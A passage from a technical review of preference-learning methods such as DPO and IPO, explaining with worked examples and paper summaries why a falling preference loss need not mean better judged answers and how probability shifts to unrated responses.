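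### Changing the weight of the reference model

Chen and colleagues had shown that the reference model holds down ranking accuracy in most cases. To study further how ranking accuracy and win rate relate, they added a coefficient γ to the part of the DPO loss that comes from the reference model. For a single pair, the loss becomes

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − βγ log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] )

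With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0, the loss no longer includes the reference model and depends only on how the model being trained ranks the two responses.

The pair used earlier to illustrate the DPO loss shows what γ does. The reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −80, so it ranked them the wrong way round by 40. Training starts from a copy of that model. With β = 0.1, the first step looks like this:

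| γ | Loss at the start | Weight of the pair in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.018 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0, training concentrates on the pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly. At γ = 2, the loss on those pairs is almost zero from the start, so training does little to correct them. A larger γ therefore makes ranking accuracy harder to raise and keeps the trained model's rankings closer to those of the reference model.

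Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and compared the best model for each. At values of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction as γ changed. At lower values, including γ = 1, which is ordinary DPO, they did not reliably do so. Nine models are too few to locate the boundary precisely, but the result agrees with the single run, in which the two measures also diverged as the model moved away from its starting point.

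They speculate that this happens because too much optimisation of the margin damages the general writing ability a model gained in pre-training. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. It connects this with some practitioners' habit of stopping after a single epoch, well before any sign of overfitting, and others' habit of choosing checkpoints by win rate.

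### Why pre-training is different

Developers are used to trusting the loss because it predicts performance much better in pre-training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that their result is the opposite of earlier findings for pre-training and instruction tuning, where loss and performance are related.

The pre-training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in real text. To lower it, a model has to give more probability to text that people wrote, which leaves less for everything else because probabilities add up to 1. A falling loss on held-out text therefore means the model is getting better at predicting the kind of writing it will have to produce.

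A preference loss doesn't have this property. It depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and that gap can widen while both responses become less probable. The lost probability has to go to other text, whose quality the preference pairs don't measure. A low preference loss on new pairs shows that the model is good at separating better from worse among other people's responses, but users ask it to write its own.

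### The probability of chosen responses and the size of the margin

If the trouble comes from chosen responses losing probability, their log-probability might predict judged quality better than the loss does. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested both this measure and the gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses. They used two instruction-tuned models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The datasets were UltraFeedback and a private collection of over 100,000 pairs covering conversation in several languages, code, safety and tool use.

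They trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six values of the main coefficient for each. Their hinge loss compares the two responses' probabilities without the reference model and adds a term that discourages the chosen response from losing probability. Every run lasted at most one epoch, which is about 1,950 steps on UltraFeedback. The learning rates were ten or twenty times the one in the Reddit experiment, so these models could change a lot during training.

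The judge was a reward model. For each of 433 prompts, it scored the trained model's answer and a competitor's, and the logistic function converted the difference into a win probability. An answer that scores 1 point higher counts as 0.73 of a win, whereas an ordinary win rate would count it as a full win. The main competitor was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Results were similar against four other models, including GPT-4o, but the same reward model scored those comparisons too, so they don't test whether its scores are accurate.

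Win probability was highest when the probability of chosen responses was in the middle of its range. When Shi and colleagues fitted this relation with a quadratic instead of a straight line, the typical error fell by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model. Some improvement is expected, because an extra term can't make a fit worse, but these reductions remove more than 40% of the variance that the straight line leaves unexplained.

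Answer length doesn't seem to account for the pattern. Its correlation with the log-probability of chosen responses was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant.

The gap between chosen and rejected responses predicted judged quality no better. On UltraFeedback, the runs with the largest gaps weren't the best, and under DPO and IPO a very large gap went with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. Combining the two readings didn't help either. The best checkpoints were again in the middle range, not among those that gave chosen responses the most probability for a given probability of rejected ones.

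Rafailov and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 as the judge. As the log-probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs fell, the win rate first rose, then declined. They concluded that some fall in log-probability is normal and even necessary for improvement.

This has a simple explanation when the reference model has been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, because those responses then resemble its own samples. The average of log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over such samples is the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. KL divergence is usually measured in the other direction, but both versions are zero at the start of training and positive once the two models differ. The fall in the chosen responses' log-probability therefore roughly measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, so it isn't surprising that judged quality peaks at some point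 as that fall grows. The argument is weaker when another model wrote the chosen responses and the reference model never trained on them.

The UltraFeedback models that gave chosen responses a higher log-probability did score better on factual questions. Shi and colleagues tested the models on two sets of these questions, with 3,610 and 7,993 items, and scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer.

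The scoring method exaggerates the difference. When asked where Dakar is on a map, one model answered "Senegal" and got 100%, while another correctly described Dakar as the capital of Senegal, on the Atlantic coast of West Africa, and got 8.7%. When GPT-4o marked the answers as correct or incorrect instead, scores were higher overall but the trend was similar. A developer who mainly wants accurate short answers may therefore have reason to keep this log-probability high, even if open-ended chat gets somewhat worse.

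Researchers still report the margin as a sign of success. *MixDPO* (2026), for instance, gives the log-probability gap on human-labelled test pairs alongside AlpacaEval win rates, arguing that win rates vary with the sampling and the judge while the gap is the same every time. That makes the gap convenient for checking how well a model separates the labelled pairs. But Shi and colleagues found that a very similar quantity can keep growing as answers get worse, so the gap isn't necessarily a good substitute for a win rate, even though it is repeatable.

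### Two proposed warning signs

Some loss of probability helps but too much does harm, so Shi and colleagues looked for a signal that would show when to stop. They proposed watching the model's next-token probabilities, particularly those of the ten most probable tokens at each step.

The first warning sign is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens. Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the tokens, is high when their probabilities are nearly equal and low when one token has most of the probability. The invented example below uses four tokens instead of ten. One of them is the chosen response's token at that position, and its probability falls throughout training.

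| Stage of training | Token from the chosen response | Other three tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 |
| Late | 0.03 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.63 |

At first, as the token from the chosen response loses probability, the options become more evenly likely and entropy rises. Shi and colleagues associate this phase with more varied answers and better performance. Later, that token becomes less likely than the alternatives, one of them gains most of the probability, and entropy falls. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability often began to fall at about the same time.

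The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the top ten tokens. The hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback got worse even though their entropy kept rising, so the first sign would not have revealed the decline. In those runs, the top ten tokens were losing probability to the rest of the vocabulary. If the top ten hold 99% of the probability, a 200-token response sampled directly from the model will contain about two tokens from outside them. At 95%, it will contain about ten such tokens, and a few odd tokens can make a sentence incoherent or switch it into another language.

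That mechanism may not fully explain the drop in win probability that Shi and colleagues measured. When generating answers, they sharpened the distribution and then sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 75% of it. A token outside the top ten could therefore appear only where the distribution was very flat. There may be such places that don't show up in the average over all positions, or the top ten tokens' falling probability may have accompanied some other change that caused the drop.

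The paper supports its claim that the two signs are strong predictors only by comparing training curves side by side. It doesn't report how often the signs appeared without a decline in quality, how often they missed one, or how much notice they would give a developer. A turning point is also hard to recognise until some time after it has passed, when quality may already be falling.

Further runs in the appendix support falling entropy as a sign of declining quality better than they support a fall in the combined probability of the top ten tokens. When the 35B model was trained on the private dataset with DPO and IPO, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in some runs, and win probability declined with it. In one set of 7B runs, entropy later recovered and so did win probability. The combined top-ten probability did not fall in any of the appendix runs, even where quality declined, so the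 evidence for that sign comes only from the hinge loss on UltraFeedback.

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping a run when entropy falls below a threshold, but they didn't test this rule or propose a value. Anyone setting a threshold would need to check how their own code computes entropy, because the paper gives the maximum as 1, while its formula, with ten tokens and base-2 logarithms, allows values up to 3.3.

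### The readings compared

| Reading | Study | Where it tracks judged quality | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, compared across checkpoints | Rafailov and colleagues | For IPO, weakly across model sizes | Within a single model size |
| Reward accuracy | Rafailov and colleagues | For IPO, weakly across model sizes | Within a single model size, and for DPO and SLiC generally |
| Validation loss, used to choose settings | Mahadik and colleagues | Moderately for chat at 1.7B, 4B and 14B | Close to zero or negative at 0.6B and 8B; inconsistent even at a fixed β |
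| Test loss within one run | Chen and colleagues | Early in training | Later, when it is still falling and the win rate has begun to drop |
| Ranking accuracy | Chen and colleagues | Early in training, and with a heavily weighted reference model | Far from the reference model, where it rises as the win rate falls |
| Log-probability of chosen responses | Shi and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues | Higher values go with better short factual answers | In open-ended tasks, where the best models are in the middle range |
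| Gap between chosen and rejected responses | Shi and colleagues | Early in training, when both tend to rise | Under DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps |
| Entropy of the ten most probable tokens | Shi and colleagues | Often turns down with quality under DPO and IPO | Hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback, where it rose as quality fell |
| Combined probability of the ten most probable tokens | Shi and colleagues | Fell with quality in hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback | Didn't fall in the 35B DPO and IPO runs that got worse |

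## Why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate

The way the losses are defined gives at least two reasons why loss is only weakly linked to judged quality. The DPO loss measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on each pair, so it can fall a long way while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. The loss is also computed only on stored responses, while the win rate depends on everything the model writes.

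### The loss at which a ranking becomes correct

Chen and colleagues, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the loss on a pair must go before the model ranks the pair correctly. Let D stand for log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), so that the ranking is correct when D is zero or more. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability. The margin is then β(D + c), and the DPO loss on the pair is

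−log σ(β(D + c))

This falls as D rises, and at D = 0 it equals −log σ(βc). The ranking is therefore correct exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.313 before the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. With c = 50, it has to fall to 0.0067. In the pair used earlier to illustrate DPO, c was 40, so the loss had to fall to 0.018, but training had only reduced it to 0.127.

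A gap of 50 isn't extreme for whole responses. For two 200-token responses, it is an average difference of 0.25 per token. A large difference in length alone can also produce it.

Chen and colleagues also derived what a perfectly trained model would do. If α is the true share of people who prefer the chosen response, the optimum of the DPO objective satisfies

π(chosen)/π(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

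Taking logarithms gives D = −c + (1/β) log[α/(1 − α)]. D is positive only if α > σ(βc), so even the ideal model ranks some pairs wrongly. The table gives both results for β = 0.1, along with the pair's weight in the gradient when the order becomes right.

| Reference favours the rejected response by | Loss at which the order becomes right | Gradient weight at that point | Share of people who must prefer the chosen response for the ideal model to rank it first |
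|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

The last column follows from the KL penalty in the objective that DPO was built to solve. When the reference model strongly favours one response, only near-unanimous preference for the other justifies moving away from the reference.

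### How often training corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured how many rankings change in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, with three random seeds for each model, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The loss had fallen mainly because margins widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. A few pairs had gone from right to wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the validation loss had started to rise.

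The KL penalty can't explain most of this. Chen and colleagues also applied the formula for the ideal model to public models, using pairs that several people had rated. For the Zephyr model trained with DPO, the formula predicted a ranking accuracy between 90% and 100%, depending on the assumed β, but the actual accuracy was 42%. The predicted range also depends partly on how they handled unanimous votes, which would imply an infinite probability ratio, so they replaced 100% agreement with a slightly lower figure. Training therefore stops far from the optimum. The gradient weights in the table may explain why, since a pair that starts with a large gap has almost no influence by the time its order is about to change.

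The flip rate comes from a single dataset, and a wrong ranking doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer, since the model may rank the chosen response lower only because it is longer. Any particular 200-token response is also so improbable that the model will almost never produce either response in the pair. The ranking of stored responses is therefore relevant to the win rate only if it indicates something about similar text that the model does write. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but their result shows that the average loss can fall steadily while most of the reference model's ranking errors remain.

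### Pairs that lose weight too early

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response. A pair's weight in the gradient can shrink before the trained model ranks the two responses correctly, a problem they call "premature satisfaction". Suppose β = 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3, and the trained model still favours it by 1. The margin is 2, so the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119.

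Reference models often favour the rejected response in a training pair. Yuan and colleagues checked the UltraFeedback training pairs with three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference: the base model, a supervised fine-tuned one, and one already tuned with SimPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model. Better references made this error less often, but even the SimPO-tuned model favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

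Their remedy, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on these pairs and leaves the DPO loss unchanged on the rest. In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight rises to 0.73. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with an average relative gain of 41.2%. A gain of that size would raise a score of 20 to about 28. If the gain holds up elsewhere, the early loss of weight affects how judges rate the model's new answers as well as how the model ranks the answers in the dataset.

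### Does DPO match reward training only with a good reference?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about the same pairs in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the best model under the RLHF objective ranks every preference pair correctly. For that model, D = −c + Δr/β, where Δr is the true reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so c must be smaller than Δr/β for every pair. When a pair fails this condition, they say, DPO improves on the reference model without necessarily agreeing with human preferences, and training can get stuck at models that still rank that pair wrongly.

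The derivation of DPO doesn't need this condition, because the step that replaces rewards with log-ratios is valid whether D is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues accept this in an appendix and say that their condition concerns whether the two objectives are equivalent. But whether the objectives share an optimum depends on the labels, not on the reference model.

Suppose 75% of people prefer the chosen response, β = 0.1, and the reference model favours the rejected one by 40. The reward difference is log 3, or about 1.1, so the best model under RLHF has D = −40 + 11 = −29. It ranks the pair wrongly, and the condition fails. Now suppose the data contain many labels for this pair, three-quarters of them one way and a quarter the other. The average DPO loss at margin z is

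−0.75 log σ(z) − 0.25 log σ(−z)

This is lowest when σ(z) = 0.75, which again gives z = 1.1 and D = −29. DPO and RLHF agree exactly, even though the condition fails.

If the data contain only one label for the pair, the loss is −log σ(z), which has no minimum at any finite z, so continued training moves D past −29 and eventually past zero. DPO then no longer shares an optimum with RLHF, but the same would be true if the reference model had ranked the pair correctly from the start. In this case, DPO would eventually put the chosen response first, while RLHF would not.

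The paper's proof switches between these two situations. Yang and colleagues use labels in their true proportions to show that the condition is sufficient, but one label per pair to show that it is necessary. In the second part, they construct a model with a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum. The reduction in loss depends on the reward difference and β, but not on the reference model's preference. The "if and only if" in their theorem therefore doesn't hold.

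The argument holds in a weaker form for real data. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets come from a single rater or include only the majority's choice, so each pair usually has one label. Similar pairs with conflicting labels may still limit the margin if the model can't memorise each one. Otherwise, nothing in the loss stops training at the point RLHF would reach. DPO is also slow to correct the reference model's larger errors. The gradient never reaches zero, so training isn't strictly stuck, but in practice the difference may not matter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 47. When c is 47 and β is 0.1, the pair's weight falls below 1% before the model's ranking of the two responses changes.

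They also report that 45.5% of pairs fail their condition, but this probably overstates the problem. Their average Δr/β is 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time at that difference. The 45.5% may therefore reflect the scale of the scores they used as rewards more than the strength of human preferences. If 90% of people preferred each chosen response, Δr/β would be 22, and about 28% of pairs would fail, by a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed gaps.

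To test the effect of a bad reference directly, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from part of the dataset. They used the resulting model as both the reference and the starting point for preference training on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own method, CPO, which requires a larger margin on each pair. The last two columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

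| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs failing the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better than DPO with every spoilt reference, which supports the view that DPO works poorly when the reference makes many ranking errors. But DPO's low scores may also have other causes, because fine-tuning on rejected responses makes the starting model write worse and leaves fewer pairs for preference training. With the ordinary reference model and an earlier judge, CPO led DPO only narrowly, by 26.6% to 25.1%.

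The same paper tested DPO with the reference gap clipped at zero, as in HyPO. This version scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. Yang and colleagues give no DPO score from the same judge with an unspoilt reference, so the result doesn't contradict the gain over DPO that Yuan and colleagues report. It suggests that clipping isn't enough to get the best results on these pairs, although in both papers the winning method was the authors' own.

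### Which evaluations preference data can support

A model that ranked every stored pair correctly could still write bad answers. In *Preference learning made easy*, Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath explain why by asking which ways of scoring a model preference data alone can justify. They propose two conditions.

- Preference-consistency: if there is one prompt, the model always gives one answer and the competitor always gives another, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer.
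- Prevalence-consistency: the score must weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the first model's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

Only one family of scores meets both conditions. Any distribution over responses is a mixture of models that each always give a single response, so prevalence-consistency makes the overall score a weighted average over individual comparisons. Preference-consistency makes the value of each comparison h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the model's response and h is any increasing function. The score is therefore the average of h(p) over prompts, the model's responses and the competitor's responses.

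If h leaves p unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h turns p into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it is the average reward minus a constant. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy don't belong to the family, because they count stored pairs regardless of how often the model would write either response.

A developer can reject the second condition. They may care more about the worst answers than about the average, or want varied answers to the same prompt, and a score that captures those aims need not be a weighted average of this kind. Zhang and Ranganath claim only that such aims bring in something beyond the preference data. Their win rate also uses the preferences of the people who labelled the data, whose tastes may differ from an LLM judge's.

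A training objective has win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves a win rate of this kind. Maximising the win rate directly has this property by definition. Adding a KL penalty weakens the property, so that an improvement means either a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference model. DPO has neither version, even though with ideal data it has the same optimum as the reward objective with a KL penalty. That shared optimum is little help in choosing between two DPO checkpoints that haven't reached it.

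### A model with three possible answers

DPO fails partly because it uses offline data. In an invented example similar to one in the paper, a prompt has three possible answers, and people always prefer A to B and B to C. The data contain only the pair in which A beats B. If β = 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss simplifies to −log[π(A)/(π(A) + π(B))].

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference |
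|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.460 | 58% |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 20% |

A tie counts as half a win. Answer A wins when the reference model gives B or C and ties when it gives A, so it scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.225 = 0.775. Answer B scores 0.325, and C scores 0.05. Model 1 therefore has a win rate of 0.60 × 0.775 + 0.35 × 0.325 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.58.

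Model 2 has a much lower loss because it makes A ten times as likely as B. It also gives C, the worst answer, 78% of the time, but this doesn't affect the loss because C appears in no pair. If the data also included pairs in which A beats C and B beats C, in equal numbers, the average loss would be 0.42 for Model 1 and 2.73 for Model 2, so Model 1, the better model, would have the lower loss.

With only three answers, collecting the missing pairs is easy, but a language model can write so many different responses that any dataset leaves out almost all of them. Having the reference model write the data doesn't solve this. Zhang and Ranganath give a version of the example in which the reference model never writes C, so sampling from it never reveals that C is bad, yet training can still make the trained model more likely to write C.

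An example like this proves that a bad model can have a low loss, but not that gradient steps from the reference model would lead to such a model.

### Why fresh samples don't restore the link

Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss could come with a lower win rate even if a developer solved the problem of missing responses by sampling new answers throughout training and having people compare them. The DPO loss averages the logarithm of σ(z), the preference probability implied by the model and the reference together, while a win rate averages a fixed function of the true preference probability. The implied and true probabilities match when the model is at the optimum but can differ a lot elsewhere.

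In one of their examples, β is again 1, and people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they therefore prefer A to C 93% of the time. Each comparison now pairs an answer from the model in training with one from the reference model, so the comparisons include every response that the model in training writes.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss on fresh samples | Win rate against the reference |
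|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Model 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.686 | 51% |
| Model 4 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 78% |

(The last two columns follow directly from the probabilities, with ties counted as half a win. The paper prints losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67% for the two trained models, which lead to the same conclusion.)

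Model 4 gives the best answer 80% of the time, yet its loss is higher than the reference model's. Compared with the reference model, it is 500 times less likely to write B but only half as likely to write C. It therefore implies a 0.4% probability that B beats C, when the true probability is 60%. Because the loss is logarithmic, this error adds a lot to it whenever C from Model 4 is paired with B from the reference model. The error affects the win rate much less, since Model 4 writes C only a fifth of the time and B almost never.

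A lower loss does not guarantee even one of a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence from the reference model, as another example with the same preferences and reference model shows. A model with probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 has a loss of 0.59, while one with 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.64. The model with the lower loss has a lower win rate, 69% compared with 70%, and a larger KL divergence, 0.87 compared with 0.86. These differences are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee. The same argument applies to the other offline preference losses, including IPO, because they also average some function other than the true preference probability.

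### Trying to optimise the win rate directly

If DPO's loss is a poor substitute for the win rate, optimising the win rate itself seems the natural alternative. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia 2.8B on two public collections, Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAssistant. The same judge model relabelled all the preference pairs and scored the trained models, so disagreement between the labels and the judge couldn't explain any gap between training and evaluation.

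They first compared RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with the win rate that each should reach at its optimum. Fine-tuning has the weakest objective in theory. When both responses in each pair come from the same starting model, its best possible win rate against that model is

0.5 + 2 × (variance of the responses' average win probabilities)

The variance is calculated across the starting model's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. For the reference model in the first three-answer example, the average win probabilities are 0.775, 0.325 and 0.05, and their variance is 0.068. Fine-tuning could therefore reach a win rate of at most about 64%, however long it continued. In the experiments, fine-tuning and DPO with a large β performed about as well as their formulas predicted. DPO with a small β fell short of its prediction, and RLHF fell well short.

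Replacing the learned reward model with the judge that produced the labels made the results worse, which suggests that an inaccurate reward model was not the cause. Further experiments covered three choices of h, four values of β and three ways of estimating preferences on both datasets, for 72 settings in all. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and 19 settings ended below 50%. No choice of h was consistently best, and smaller values of β often did not give the higher win rates expected in theory.

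Training loss predicted win rate better than any of these design choices did. A rank correlation test between the two gave a p-value of 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for β and 0.97 for the method of estimating preferences. These p-values measure the evidence for a relationship, not how strong it is. The result is surprising because changing h or β also changes the scale of the loss, which should have obscured any common trend. Many runs had probably failed to optimise their objective. A lower loss identified the runs that had succeeded, and these gave better answers because the objectives are built on the win rate.

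The experiment used one fairly small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, so better optimisation might change the results. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF has the best theoretical properties, followed by DPO and then supervised fine-tuning, but that supervised fine-tuning is the easiest to optimise, followed by DPO and then RLHF. They suggest this may be why combining the methods is useful. They also recommend running RLHF with several random seeds.

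## Where the probability goes when the loss falls

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the worked example, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen response and −18 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −30 and −50 also differ by 20, so they give the same loss, but the chosen response is then less than a ten-trillionth as probable as it was at the start of training. The probability this pair lost must have gone to responses that nobody rated.

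A single 200-token response starts with so little probability (about 10⁻⁵² in the example) that lowering it frees almost none for other responses. The fall still matters because a network uses the same parameters to generate every response. A log-ratio of −30 over 200 tokens makes each token about 14% less likely on average, and this usually makes similar sentences in new answers less likely too.

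### Infinitely many models with the same loss

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues turn this observation into a proposition. Suppose we list the log-ratio of every possible response to every prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the two entries in each preference pair. The list is far longer than any dataset. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single Reddit post has about 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token summaries, while the experiment had 92,000 pairs in total. Many changes to the list therefore leave all of these differences, and so the loss, unchanged. In linear algebra, these changes form the null space of the matrix of comparisons.

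The proof starts from a model that minimises the loss. A change from the null space lowers the log-probabilities of some responses in the data without affecting the loss, but leaves the probabilities adding up to less than 1. The missing probability then goes to a response that appears in no pair. The new model also minimises the loss, and since the change can have any size, there are infinitely many such models.

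The proposition has two conditions. Every prompt must have some response outside the data, which is nearly always true, and the null space must include a change that affects only responses in the data. Any dataset of pairs meets the second condition, because subtracting the same amount from both log-probabilities in a pair is such a change. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition harder to meet and offer contradictory labels as a way to meet it. Contradictory labels are instead useful because they give DPO a finite minimum for the proof to start from. With only one label per pair, the DPO loss has no minimum, although every model still shares its loss with infinitely many others.

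The paper's example has one prompt, three answers and two preference labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's. The table adds an invented reference model that gives A and B equal probability.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
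|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.11 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 | 1.36 |
| Model 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.693 | 2.28 |

Rafailov and colleagues also count a model that always answers C as a minimiser. Strictly, that model is a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but a model can come arbitrarily close to it without increasing the loss. The KL penalty in RLHF would differ between these models, because it covers everything a model writes. DPO's derivation includes that penalty, but a loss computed on a finite set of pairs does not enforce it for responses outside the set.

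Training may not lead to such extreme models, though. In this example the reference model already minimises the loss, so the average gradient is zero and training on both labels together would leave the model unchanged. Predicting where probability goes in practice requires looking at the path that training takes.

### A language with 27 sentences

Rafailov and colleagues studied that path in a setting small enough to track every possible output. A recurrent neural network made three successive choices, each from three options, so it could produce 27 sequences. They fine-tuned it on three of those sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair from the three. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

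A substantial share of the probability usually ended up concentrated on a few sequences outside the pair. With IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair could lose most of their probability. IPO's squared loss keeps the margin near a target but doesn't fix either log-probability.

The DPO results varied between runs. In one run at β = 0.1, the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, but three repeats distributed the probability differently. Rafailov and colleagues see this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. The variation also makes any single run weak evidence about where probability tends to go. The experiment used only one preference pair, which is extremely little data, and the third fine-tuning sequence, which was not in the pair, would have started with perhaps a third of the probability.

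Their summarisation models give some indication of which unrated responses gain probability. They measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of summaries the models had written. Length predicted the reward much better in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and better in models kept close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, generalises from the preference pairs mainly through simple features such as length.

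### Likelihood displacement in one-word answers

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the chosen responses also falls. They call the displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse. Reports of displacement are common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* cites eleven papers on it.

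Earlier explanations included long responses, large numbers of training examples, limited model capacity and the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models to give the chosen answer, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens.

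| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes and its variants; a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah"; variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
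| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never; variants of Sure |

The probabilities are averages over the ten runs and show the largest fall during training. A variant is the same word with different capitalisation or a space in front, which models treat as a separate token.

The size of the fall in probability doesn't show whether it did any harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability to other ways of writing yes, which a reader would barely notice. Gemma's "No" lost only a third of its probability, but "yes" was among the tokens that gained. Harm occurred when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. Displacement also appeared with IPO and in models without supervised fine-tuning.

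### Why similar responses cause displacement

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's internal vectors. Before predicting a token, a language model condenses the preceding text into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector and the hidden embedding. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

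When the responses are single tokens, a training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This changes the scores of all tokens, including those that were neither chosen nor rejected. A token's score rises most if its vector points in that direction.

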